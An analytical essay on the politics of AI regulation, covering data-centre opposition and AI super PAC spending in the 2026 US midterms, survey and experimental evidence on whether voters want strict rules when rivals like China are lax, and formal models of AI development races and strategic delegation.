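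The politics are different for restrictions on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, because neighbours have a concentrated interest in stopping them. They live with the noise and worry about their water and electricity bills. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65 per cent opposed data centres in their community. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. In November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres according to Talking Points Memo, or 39 according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Because these measures went directly to voters, legislatures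 could not stall them.

A national AI bill has no such shortcut. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that change becomes harder as more actors must agree to it and as their views move further apart. In Washington, a bill needs a majority in the House, normally 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Even with their 56 Senate seats, Democrats need four Republican votes to end debate. If a bill had a 70 per cent chance at each of these three stages, and the chances were independent, it would become law only 34 per cent of the time. Opponents need to stop it at only one stage, and access to lawmakers can help an industry block or dilute a bill (NDTV Profit, 2026).

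Committee chairs and party leaders can also stop a bill by never bringing it to a vote. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins showed in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that the majority party in the House seldom allows a final vote on a bill that most of its own members oppose. Without a vote, members don't have to go on record against a popular proposal, so voters have less to punish. The 2026 election gave Democrats this control in both chambers, which may matter more for AI rules than any individual candidate's victory.

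### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate that spending with candidates, tried to influence which AI rules the next Congress would pass. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes their aims, and NDTV Profit gives their results:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
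|---|---|---|
| Aim | stronger safeguards | light national rules that override state laws |
| Prominent backers | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | over $63 million, by its own figures | at least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races uncalled |

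Spending totals vary by source. The two totals in the table add up to at least $117 million, but Stan cites a tracker that found AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate races.

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI, so the win rates don't show that it had the more popular cause or the better strategy. If 40 of its 48 candidates had been certain to win (the 40 is hypothetical), its win rate would have been at least 83 per cent without any spending. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, relaying a report by WIRED, says that most of the group's candidates in competitive races were defeated.

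The national swing to the Democrats makes the win rates even harder to interpret. Compared with 2024, women moved 13 points towards the Democrats and men 16, according to KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026). The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports. In the closest races, most Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* confirms that Public First had supported several of the losers. A candidate's party therefore seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI industry paid for the advertisements.

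AI money funded both networks, so this was not a contest between the industry and the public either. Public First Action, part of the Public First network, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave to a nonprofit in the network on the condition that the money not pay for election campaigns, although Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First. In Wilson's terms, a fight between two well-funded groups looks more like interest-group politics than a public uprising against a few companies.

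Many voters may not have known that the fight was about AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that both networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject. A candidate who won with a network's help therefore didn't necessarily win because voters shared that network's views on regulation.

### Bores and Graham

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for AI developers. Bores lost the primary, in which Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

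Bores had more of the industry's money than the other side did, so his loss doesn't show that industry money beat public demand. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan points out, so the voters didn't choose a candidate who opposed regulation. Leading the Future may even have helped Bores at first. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores was far from the front-runner when the network attacked, and that becoming its first target boosted his campaign.

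The money could still have worked as a warning. A legislator who watched a network spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, even if the spending didn't cause the defeat. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety". But according to NDTV Profit, the attack also mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees.

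In South Carolina's Senate race, by contrast, the industry backed the loser. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, or $4.1 million by NDTV Profit's count, to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Public First's co-leader Brad Carson, who took the result as proof that supporting data centres "can't help you".

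One race can't prove that. A national swing of 13 to 16 points would have removed most of an 18-point lead by itself, although comparing a Senate race with a presidential one is rough. The rest could have come from data centres, the candidates, or Andrews's other proposals, such as protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. The late spending doesn't show that AI money repels voters either, because Graham's backers stepped in when the seat already looked at risk.

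Cryptocurrency attracted less public anger than AI. According to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* (2026), a Greek report based on MarketWatch's coverage, the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent nearly $200 million in 2024, partly to remove Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and helped make Washington much friendlier to the industry. Leading the Future copied the strategy but struggled. Weigel's explanation is close to Culpepper's theory: only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, while anger about AI was spreading quickly. Brown's election results, however, are a reason not to credit salience too readily. He lost in 2024, a good year for Republicans, and won in 2026, a very good one for Democrats, although the crypto industry spent $64 million against his second campaign.

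### Did AI change votes?

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 per cent of voters in the NBC exit poll said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Together these make up the widely quoted 56 per cent. Daily Caller News Foundation describes the same figure as covering both AI and data centres, but neither description separates out concern about frontier models.

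Shortly before the election, another NBC poll found that only 3 per cent of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Reason reports that sceptics used this to dismiss talk of a "data center election". The two results don't conflict, because voters can consider an issue crucial without ranking it first. Reason also points out that voters' main worry about data centres is the price of electricity, so some who chose the cost of living may have had data centres in mind.

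Neither question measures e. To estimate it, a pollster would need to know how many people would have voted differently if a candidate had taken a different position on AI, and people may not know that about themselves. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party. Most of the opponents evidently didn't care enough about the issue to switch, or saw no difference between the candidates. Another CBS News report on the exit polls (2026) attributes the Republicans' defeat to the economic issues that had helped Trump win in 2024.

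The August survey described by Talking Points Memo offers some evidence on the other side. Among people who opposed data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opponents still leaned Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But this is a correlation, and some people may have settled on a Democrat first and then adopted that candidate's view of data centres.

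An analysis posted on social media and cited by Reason found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats couldn't use the issue to set themselves apart. Democrats in difficult seats, who would have done worse anyway, may also have been more willing to try the subject.

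### What politicians did before the vote

If Reason's explanation is right, the election results understate the influence of public opinion. When public opinion has already led both candidates to adopt the popular position, the issue can't decide who wins. Evidence that politicians anticipate public opinion therefore has to come mostly from what they did before election day.

Several Republicans changed course. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Ken Paxton, the party's candidate for the Senate there, also dropped his earlier support. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's funders opposed and won the governorship. These are only three politicians,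 and journalists tend to report on the ones who change their minds. Still, Abbott and Donalds went against wealthy interests aligned with their own party, and fear of voters is a plausible reason.

The AI networks also became more cautious. Sledge's analysis of federal records, published five days before the election, found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future said, according to UA.News, that money goes further in primaries, where it can make candidates better known and shape their views on AI. Both could be true, but only the first implies that the industry feared voters.

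Abbott's case also shows how little an official may have to give up. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits after the announcement, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause one "in name only" and won the election. Paxton lost too. The national swing might have defeated both men whatever they did, but other politicians might still conclude from their losses that a late change of position doesn't work.

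Officials who kept their seats will now act on what they believe happened. A representative who thinks Graham lost the Senate seat because of data centres has a reason to change position, even if inflation was the real cause. In the syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of opposing voters on AI than of the industry's spending. Returning members' votes on bills that would impose real costs on developers will test that prediction, especially the votes of Republicans who only narrowly won re-election.

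Lawmakers may instead look for something that voters will notice more easily. A representative can oppose a local data centre in front of a crowd, and everyone nearby will know whether the company builds it, but hardly any constituents will find out if the same representative weakened a testing requirement for frontier models in committee.

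## Whether voters want strict rules when rivals have none

A legislator who weakens a testing requirement can defend the vote by saying that Chinese developers would not have had to meet it. Whether that defence works depends on how voters react when rivals are lax. In the earlier model, the electoral reward e for a binding rule was the same whatever rivals did. But some voters may want strict AI rules only if other countries adopt them too.

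Social scientists use the term "conditional cooperators" for people who will make a sacrifice if others make it too. They may think it unfair to accept limits that others avoid, or doubt that one country's restraint will achieve anything. If most voters think this way, support for strict rules should fall when rivals stay lax. Support should hold if voters instead judge a rule by its effects at home and by principle. Someone who wants hospitals to use only tested AI systems benefits from the tests whatever China does, and someone who thinks it wrong to release an unsafe product will still think so when other countries allow it.

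The difference could change what a government does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that voters' reward for a binding rule is 10 if they expect rivals to match it and 4 if they don't. With a one-in-five chance of matching, the average reward, e, is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2. The binding rule's value to the government falls from 1 in the original example to 5.2 + 2 − 3 − 8 = −3.8, which is worse than having no rule. The government would also need a 69 per cent chance of matching, up from 60 per cent, before it preferred the binding rule to a symbolic one.

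### How an experiment can tell

Pollsters can ask people whether their support for strict AI rules depends on what other countries do. But respondents then have to predict their own reactions, and some will give whichever answer sounds more principled. Pollsters can also compare support among people who think China regulates AI loosely and people who think it regulates AI strictly, but something else, such as a distrust of all regulators, could explain any difference.

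An experiment avoids both problems by randomising what respondents hear. Researchers could tell one group that China requires the same safety tests as a proposed American law, tell another that China requires none, and ask everyone whether they support the law. If support differs by more than chance would explain, the information caused the difference. A third group told nothing about China would show whether the first message raised support or the second lowered it.

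The groups have to be large. With 1,000 people in each and support near 60 per cent, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points. With 100 people in each, it is about 14 points, so the researchers could easily miss a real effect.

### Evidence from climate policy

Researchers have studied these reactions most closely in climate policy, which raises the same free-rider problem. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, began with existing polls from 26 countries. In a 2009 German Marshall Fund poll of 12 European countries and the United States, an average of 79 per cent favoured doing as much as possible about climate change even if others did less, while 21 per cent favoured doing only as much as others. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86 per cent supported acting regardless of what others did, but the question was whether the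 respondent's country had "a responsibility" to act, and that wording may have encouraged people to say yes.

The support in these figures doesn't seem to depend on people thinking that unconditional action will cost nothing. In the World Bank poll, those who expected higher energy prices supported it at least as strongly as those who didn't. Support also seems to stay high when the question names China. In nine American surveys between 2002 and 2013, about 80 per cent of people with an opinion wanted the United States to cut emissions regardless of what other countries did, while 9 per cent wanted cuts only if both industrial countries and developing ones such as China and India made them too.

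Tingley and Tomz then described five situations to 708 American adults recruited online. In these situations, most other countries either kept their use of fossil fuels the same or increased or reduced it by a small or large amount. Respondents said what the United States should do in each case, and the researchers scored the answers from −100 for a large increase to 100 for a large cut. The average was 53 when other countries changed nothing, 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones. It was no lower when other countries increased their use than when they changed nothing.

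Part of the reason is that people reacted in opposite directions. When other countries slightly increased their use, 7 per cent of respondents wanted the United States to do less and 9 per cent wanted it to do more. Across all five situations, 55 per cent never changed their answer, 23 per cent consistently followed other countries and 5 per cent consistently did the opposite. Some of this last group wanted to make up for other countries' pollution, and others thought the United States could do less once other countries were doing the work.

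Respondents saw all five situations, so they could tell what the researchers were comparing, and some may have kept their answers the same to seem consistent. The sample leaned towards Democrats, although Republicans showed much the same pattern.

Tingley and Tomz did randomise one part of the study. All respondents read about a country that had gone back on its word and greatly increased its use of fossil fuels. Half read that the country had merely said it would cut back, and half that it had promised to do so in a treaty. They could choose more than one response:

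| What the United States should do | Country had only said it would cut | Country had signed a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise it publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade with it | 37% | 51% |
| Take military action | 2% | 3% |
| Use more fossil fuels itself | 3% | 2% |
| Nothing | 19% | 11% |

Hardly anyone wanted to retaliate by polluting more, but many were willing to punish the country in other ways, especially if it had broken a treaty. Support for cutting off trade rose by 14 points, plus or minus seven.

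### Experiments in China and elsewhere

Bernauer, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Unilateral or Reciprocal Climate Policy?*, recruited 1,067 people in China through social media. In their first experiment, a control group read nothing about other countries. Everyone else read about an actual emissions pledge by the United States, the European Union or India, along with a fictional statement that most experts considered it fair or unfair. Average support for Chinese climate policy was higher in all six of these groups than in the control group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the American pledge, and only by a lenient test. When the American or Indian pledge was called fair instead of unfair, support was higher by about 15 per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied), which was too little to rule out chance. Even the "unfair" countries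 had promised to cut emissions, so the experiment didn't show how people react to a rival that does nothing.

In the second experiment, some respondents read that other countries' inaction would leave global warming unsolved, or that it would make Chinese exports less competitive and cost jobs. Both arguments lowered support for China acting alone, but neither effect was statistically significant. In every group, between 50 and 65 per cent of respondents still wanted China to cut emissions regardless of what other countries did.

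Bernauer and colleagues' groups were too small to establish their conclusion that support for acting alone is robust. They divided 1,032 people among nine groups of about 115, so the margin of error on a difference in support between groups would be about 13 points. The competitiveness argument could have lowered support by ten points without the researchers detecting it. Their sample was also young and highly educated, and may have included so many committed supporters of climate policy that no argument could have changed overall support much.

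In a survey published in 2019, students and other adults in the United States and China said whether their country should sign a treaty to cut emissions. On average, both Americans and Chinese were less supportive if they learned that the other country would not sign than if they heard nothing about its decision. Learning that the other country would sign had a weaker and less consistent effect. It raised support among American adults but made no noticeable difference to American college students, and it did not make Chinese respondents more supportive.

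Michael Bechtel, Kenneth Scheve and a colleague studied domestic policies that impose costs on households. *Public more likely to support climate action if other countries commit* (2022) reports that raising the domestic carbon price reduced support by only about five percentage points when other industrialised countries also imposed high costs. The University of Cologne's summary of the research says people found joint action fairer and more likely to work.

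Tam, Ohnuma and colleagues (2025), in *They reduce, we reduce*, surveyed 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States. People who thought other countries were making a greater effort supported climate policy at home more strongly. The link was weaker among those who felt a personal obligation to fight climate change or who wanted their country to act unconditionally, although this varied between countries.

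### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different policies. A domestic emissions law does some good even if other countries have none, but a treaty achieves much less if the other large polluter stays out. A person can therefore oppose joining the treaty and still support the law. The 2019 results don't show that voters would abandon a domestic AI rule because China lacked one.

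Voters can want to punish a lax country without wanting to loosen their own country's rules. Most of Tingley and Tomz's respondents who would have cut off trade with a polluter did not want the United States to pollute more. A government with voters like these might keep its own rule and win support for pressuring rivals, which would address the competitive loss d without giving up the safety benefit b.

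Tam and colleagues found only a correlation, which may arise because people who already support climate policy pay more attention to foreign solar farms. The experiments suggest that other countries' efforts have some effect on opinion, but probably a smaller one than the word "conditional" implies. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022), in *Domestic provision of global public goods*, also ran experiments in China and the United States and concluded that other countries' behaviour affects opinion only in some circumstances.

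Public support for strict rules also seems to depend on whether other governments' promises are conditional. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten countries with high emissions. A government's pledge made people in other countries more supportive of ambitious climate policy only if it was unconditional. If AI is similar, an American offer to regulate developers on condition that China does the same would do little to build support for regulation in China.

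The climate evidence favours a mixture of the two hypotheses. Most people say they would act regardless, and a minority would do more if others did. There is little sign that support for domestic action collapses when others do nothing, but the experiments that tested this used samples too small or too unusual to rule out a moderate fall.

### Whether free-riding explains climate policy at all

If voters are willing to act alone, something other than free-riding may be holding governments back. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with political elites, and found the evidence for free-riding weak compared with the theory's influence. They attribute climate policy mainly to conflict within countries over who gains and loses. On this view, a government fails to cut emissions because coal companies and their allies defeat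 the supporters of cuts, regardless of what other governments do.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) challenged Aklin and Mildenberger's argument in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*. They say it relies on two predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger draw from free-riding models: countries will match one another's policies, and they will not act without a formal agreement to limit free-riding. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that the evidence supports neither.

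But free-riding doesn't always produce those patterns. Suppose ten identical countries each choose a level of effort, a. Each unit of effort by any country is worth 2 to each of the ten, and a country's own effort reduces its payoff by a²/2. One more unit then adds 2 to the country's payoff and subtracts roughly a, so a self-interested country stops at a = 2, whatever the others do. But that unit is worth 20 to the ten countries together, so they would all be better off if each chose a = 20. Every country here acts without an agreement and ignores what the others do, yet makes only a tenth of the effort that would be best for the group.

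Aklin and Mildenberger were not persuaded by their critics, and the title of their 2023 reply states their position: *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. The example doesn't refute that position, because it shows only that free-riding could have produced the observed behaviour, not that it did.

If Aklin and Mildenberger's account also fits AI, the main obstacle to strict rules is opposition from AI companies and their political allies, and a coalition that defeats them at home could get a strict rule even while China stays lax. If the main obstacle is free-riding, defeating that opposition may not be enough. Voters' willingness to act alone is compatible with both accounts, since a government may hold back for fear of competitors even when its voters would not.

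### What Americans say about AI and China

In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe described an early experiment that tested arguments about an AI race with China. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. A control group read nothing more, while the others each read one of three short news articles. One article quoted a national security official and urged the United States to stay ahead. The other two warned that a race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

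Respondents then rated how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the race. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, perhaps on common safety standards, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

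Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. But testing three articles on two statements meant six comparisons. If the tests were independent and no article had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would still be about one in four. The similar Hawking article had no clear effect, which is another reason to be cautious about the Musk result. Respondents still thought cooperation was possible, on average putting the chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI systems follow human values at 48 per cent.

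A more recent survey suggests that Americans still want both safety and leadership. The research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 10, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that, in the same survey, 78 per cent rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher. Because 72 and 78 add up to 150, at least half of the respondents must have rated both American leadership and oversight at 6 or higher.

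Worry about China was associated with whom people chose to oversee AI, but not with a preference for no oversight. When people were asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI, the most popular single answer was "none of the above". Those who gave a substantive answer most often chose a multinational or public–private partnership. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership was associated with about 14 per cent higher odds of choosing the American government over "none of the above". This concern was also associated with greater trust in private firms, whereas people who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership.

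In a survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave respondents briefings and the strongest arguments that experts on each side could offer before asking for their views. Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against testing and auditing AI programs convincing, including the claim that excessive caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79 per cent wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives, such as those used in hiring and healthcare, to pass a government test before use (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

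Respondents to the same survey also considered a treaty banning weapons that can choose and fire on targets without human control. One argument against the treaty was that enemies who used such weapons could gain an advantage if the United States and its allies held back. Most respondents found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74 per cent still favoured a ban with an international agency to enforce it. This was the survey's closest test of whether fear of lax rivals weakens support for strict rules. But everyone saw the arguments on both sides, so the survey can't show how many people the warning about enemies put off.

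Change Research, a polling company, put the trade-off with China more bluntly in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. In the company's March 2025 survey, a majority had also preferred stricter rules that made American firms less competitive, while a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

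A CBS News poll in September 2026 also found that most respondents wanted both a slowdown in AI development and an American lead over China. Many voters may expect to have both, and a politician who promises both can put off choosing between them. Support for working with other countries is weaker. Respondents to Fox News' May poll split almost evenly on it, and Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment similarly had no clear preference between national and international rules.

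### What the AI surveys leave open

None of these AI surveys randomly varied what respondents heard about China's own rules. The Change Research question comes closest, but it concerns losing the lead, and the United States could lose or keep its lead whether or not China has strict rules. The majority for stricter rules suggests that many voters would accept a competitive loss, at least in a poll. Measuring conditional cooperation would also require knowing how much larger that majority would be if China had adopted the same rules, which this question can't show.

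The climate experiments can't substitute for evidence on AI, because a lax rival poses a different threat in AI. Burning more coal gives a rival some cheap energy, but building a more capable model might give it a military advantage. Voters who would cut emissions unilaterally could therefore be less willing to restrain frontier developers unilaterally. The benefits of other AI rules depend less on China. Testing the software that American employers use to screen job applicants protects those applicants whatever China's rules are, so lax Chinese rules may reduce support for such tests less than support for limits on frontier models.

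Voters would also have to believe what they heard about China. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China and found that people in each country trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. An American conditional cooperator who assumes Beijing won't enforce its rules would react to a strict Chinese law much as if China had no law. Li also found that people who supported international cooperation trusted other actors more, including the rival. News of stricter Chinese rules may therefore be most convincing to Americans who already want to work with China.

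## How governments respond to what rivals do

Strict AI rules in one country can lead a rival government to make its own rules stricter or laxer. If China adopted strict rules and Americans believed it had, the American government would have less to fear from regulating its own developers, because their Chinese competitors would bear similar costs. But it might also have less to gain, if the Chinese rules had already made a catastrophe less likely.

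### Strategic complements and substitutes

Two countries' policies are strategic complements if strict rules in one give the other more reason to adopt them, and strategic substitutes if they give it less reason. In the earlier model of a government's choice, when rivals are more likely to match a rule, q rises and the expected competitive loss falls, but the rivals' rules may also reduce the home benefit, b.

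The table gives two invented cases, both with a direct cost c of 3. Under fierce competition, the electoral reward e and the competitive loss d are both 10, and a strict rival reduces b from 2 to 0.5. Under shared danger, e is 0, d is 1, and a strict rival reduces b from 8 to 2.

| Case | Binding rule, rival lax | Binding rule, rival strict | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fierce competition | 10 + 2 − 3 − 10 = −1 | 10 + 0.5 − 3 = 7.5 | symbolic rule, worth 5 |
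| Shared danger | 8 − 3 − 1 = 4 | 2 − 3 = −1 | no rule, worth 0 |

The government passes a binding rule under fierce competition only if its rival has one. When the danger is shared, it does so only if its rival has no such rule, because it would rather free-ride on a rival's rule than pass its own.

Two governments in fierce competition can get stuck with lax rules because neither wants to tighten them alone, even though neither would want to go back if both were strict. This is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would want to go back. But if undercutting a strict rival brought a gain, h, of more than 2.5, the symbolic rule would again beat the binding one. In general, if k is the fall in b, a rival's switch from lax to strict changes the advantage of a binding rule by d − h − k. The two governments' policies are complements if this change is positive and substitutes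 if it is negative.

A rival's rule can lower or raise the benefit b of a government's own rule. If European and American regulators test the same model, the Europeans may find most of the faults and leave the Americans little to discover. But suppose lax American developers have a 20 per cent chance of causing a global disaster and lax Chinese developers, independently, a 50 per cent chance. While China is lax, an American rule that removes the American risk cuts the total risk from 60 to 50 per cent. If a Chinese rule has removed the Chinese risk, the same American rule cuts the total from 20 per cent to zero, so it is worth twice as much.

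*The Politics of Global Public Goods* (Harstad, 2024) derives the substitutes case for pollution. If each extra tonne does more harm than the last, a cut by one country makes another country's emissions less harmful, so the other country emits more, which economists call leakage. If every tonne does the same harm, one country's cut doesn't change the other's best choice, so there is no leakage.

Researchers often study whether governments react to each other by testing whether one government's policy moves with its neighbours'. Fredriksson and List (2002), in *Chasing the Smokestack*, warn that looking at one policy at a time may be too narrow, because governments can compete with several at once. For example, a country could require the same safety tests as a rival and still attract developers with cheap electricity for data centres.

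### How many competitors, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

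A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × enmity, so the gain is x × s × enmity/µ. The cost is x/n, the added chance of disaster in a race the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

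s = µ / (n × enmity)

The risk of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if the formula gives an s of 1 or more. More teams and more enmity increase the risk. A larger µ reduces it, because differences in capability matter more and cutting corners on safety gives a team less of an advantage.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

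| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak will gamble. Extra competitors can reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, with µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

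Armstrong and colleagues' model does not show that developers should hide their test results, because it leaves out regulators, who could use those results to stop a dangerous release. Its concept of enmity is more useful for understanding governments. Officials who believe that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe have an enmity of 1. If two teams know each other's capabilities and µ is 2, halving that enmity cuts the risk of catastrophe from 42 to 23 per cent.

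### When competition rewards carelessness

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when society would prefer developers to be safe and when competition would make them safe anyway. In its model, pairs of developers race over a number of rounds. Safe developers pay a cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the cost and move at a higher speed, s, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. A developer that is always unsafe has probability p_r of suffering this setback.

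When the race is short and the final prize, B, dwarfs everything earned along the way, the comparison is simple. If both developers are safe over W rounds, each can expect B/2W per round. If both are unsafe, they finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p_r, so each can expect (1 − p_r)sB/2W. Safety is better for the pair when 1 > (1 − p_r)s, which rearranges to:

p_r > 1 − 1/s

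If unsafe developers are 50 per cent faster, s is 1.5 and the risk threshold is 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 per cent. Above that threshold, both developers do better if both are careful.

Competition leads developers to be safe only when the risk is much higher, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one gets almost nothing, while the unsafe one can take the whole prize. Han and colleagues assumed that developers tend to copy whoever is doing best, and found that safe behaviour spreads only if p_r > 1 − 1/(3s), where p_r is the risk and s is the speed. At a speed of 1.5, that threshold is 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, developers would be better off if all were safe, but competition makes them unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there.

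Even when carelessness saves hardly any time (s barely above 1), competition selects it until the risk reaches about 67 per cent, because a tiny lead wins the entire prize. Safety is better for the pair at almost any risk in this case, so the zone where competition selects carelessness against their joint interest stays wide. Adding more competitors widens it.

Reciprocity doesn't help much in a short race. When Han and colleagues included developers that start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move, the thresholds stayed the same. In a long race, where the prize is far off and most income comes from products sold along the way, safe behaviour usually prevails without regulation. They even found cases where more risk-taking would be better.

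That last result depends on measuring welfare by the developers' average payoff. If harm to the public were also counted, safety would be worthwhile at a lower level of risk. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds regulators to the model and finds that companies in the dilemma zone become safe if they expect the regulator to be good enough at catching unsafe behavior. None of these race models includes voters, or governments that react to one another's laws. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists how AI development and regulation shape each other as a subject for future research.

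### Why voters might send a reluctant negotiator

*International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting* (Buchholz, Haupt and Peters, 2005) uses an economic model to show that voters may support a politician who is less green than they are. This is strategic delegation, in which voters choose a representative whose preferences differ from their own to get a better result from other countries.

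A two-country version of Harstad's model, with the same numbers as the earlier ten-country example, shows how this can undo the gains from an agreement. Each unit of effort is worth 2 to every country, and an effort of x costs x²/2. Acting alone, each country still chooses x = 2 and gets 2 × 4 − 2 = 6. A treaty could raise both efforts to 4 and both payoffs to 2 × 8 − 8 = 8. But in this model a reluctant negotiator lowers only their own country's effort, so voters in each country elect someone who thinks each unit of effort costs 2 more than the voters think it does. The two negotiators then agree on an effort of 2 each, the same as without a treaty.

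Buchholz and colleagues found that, for a global pollutant, voters would elect politicians who ignored the environment completely, which would make an agreement between their governments worthless. Pollution could even be lower if the governments couldn't negotiate.

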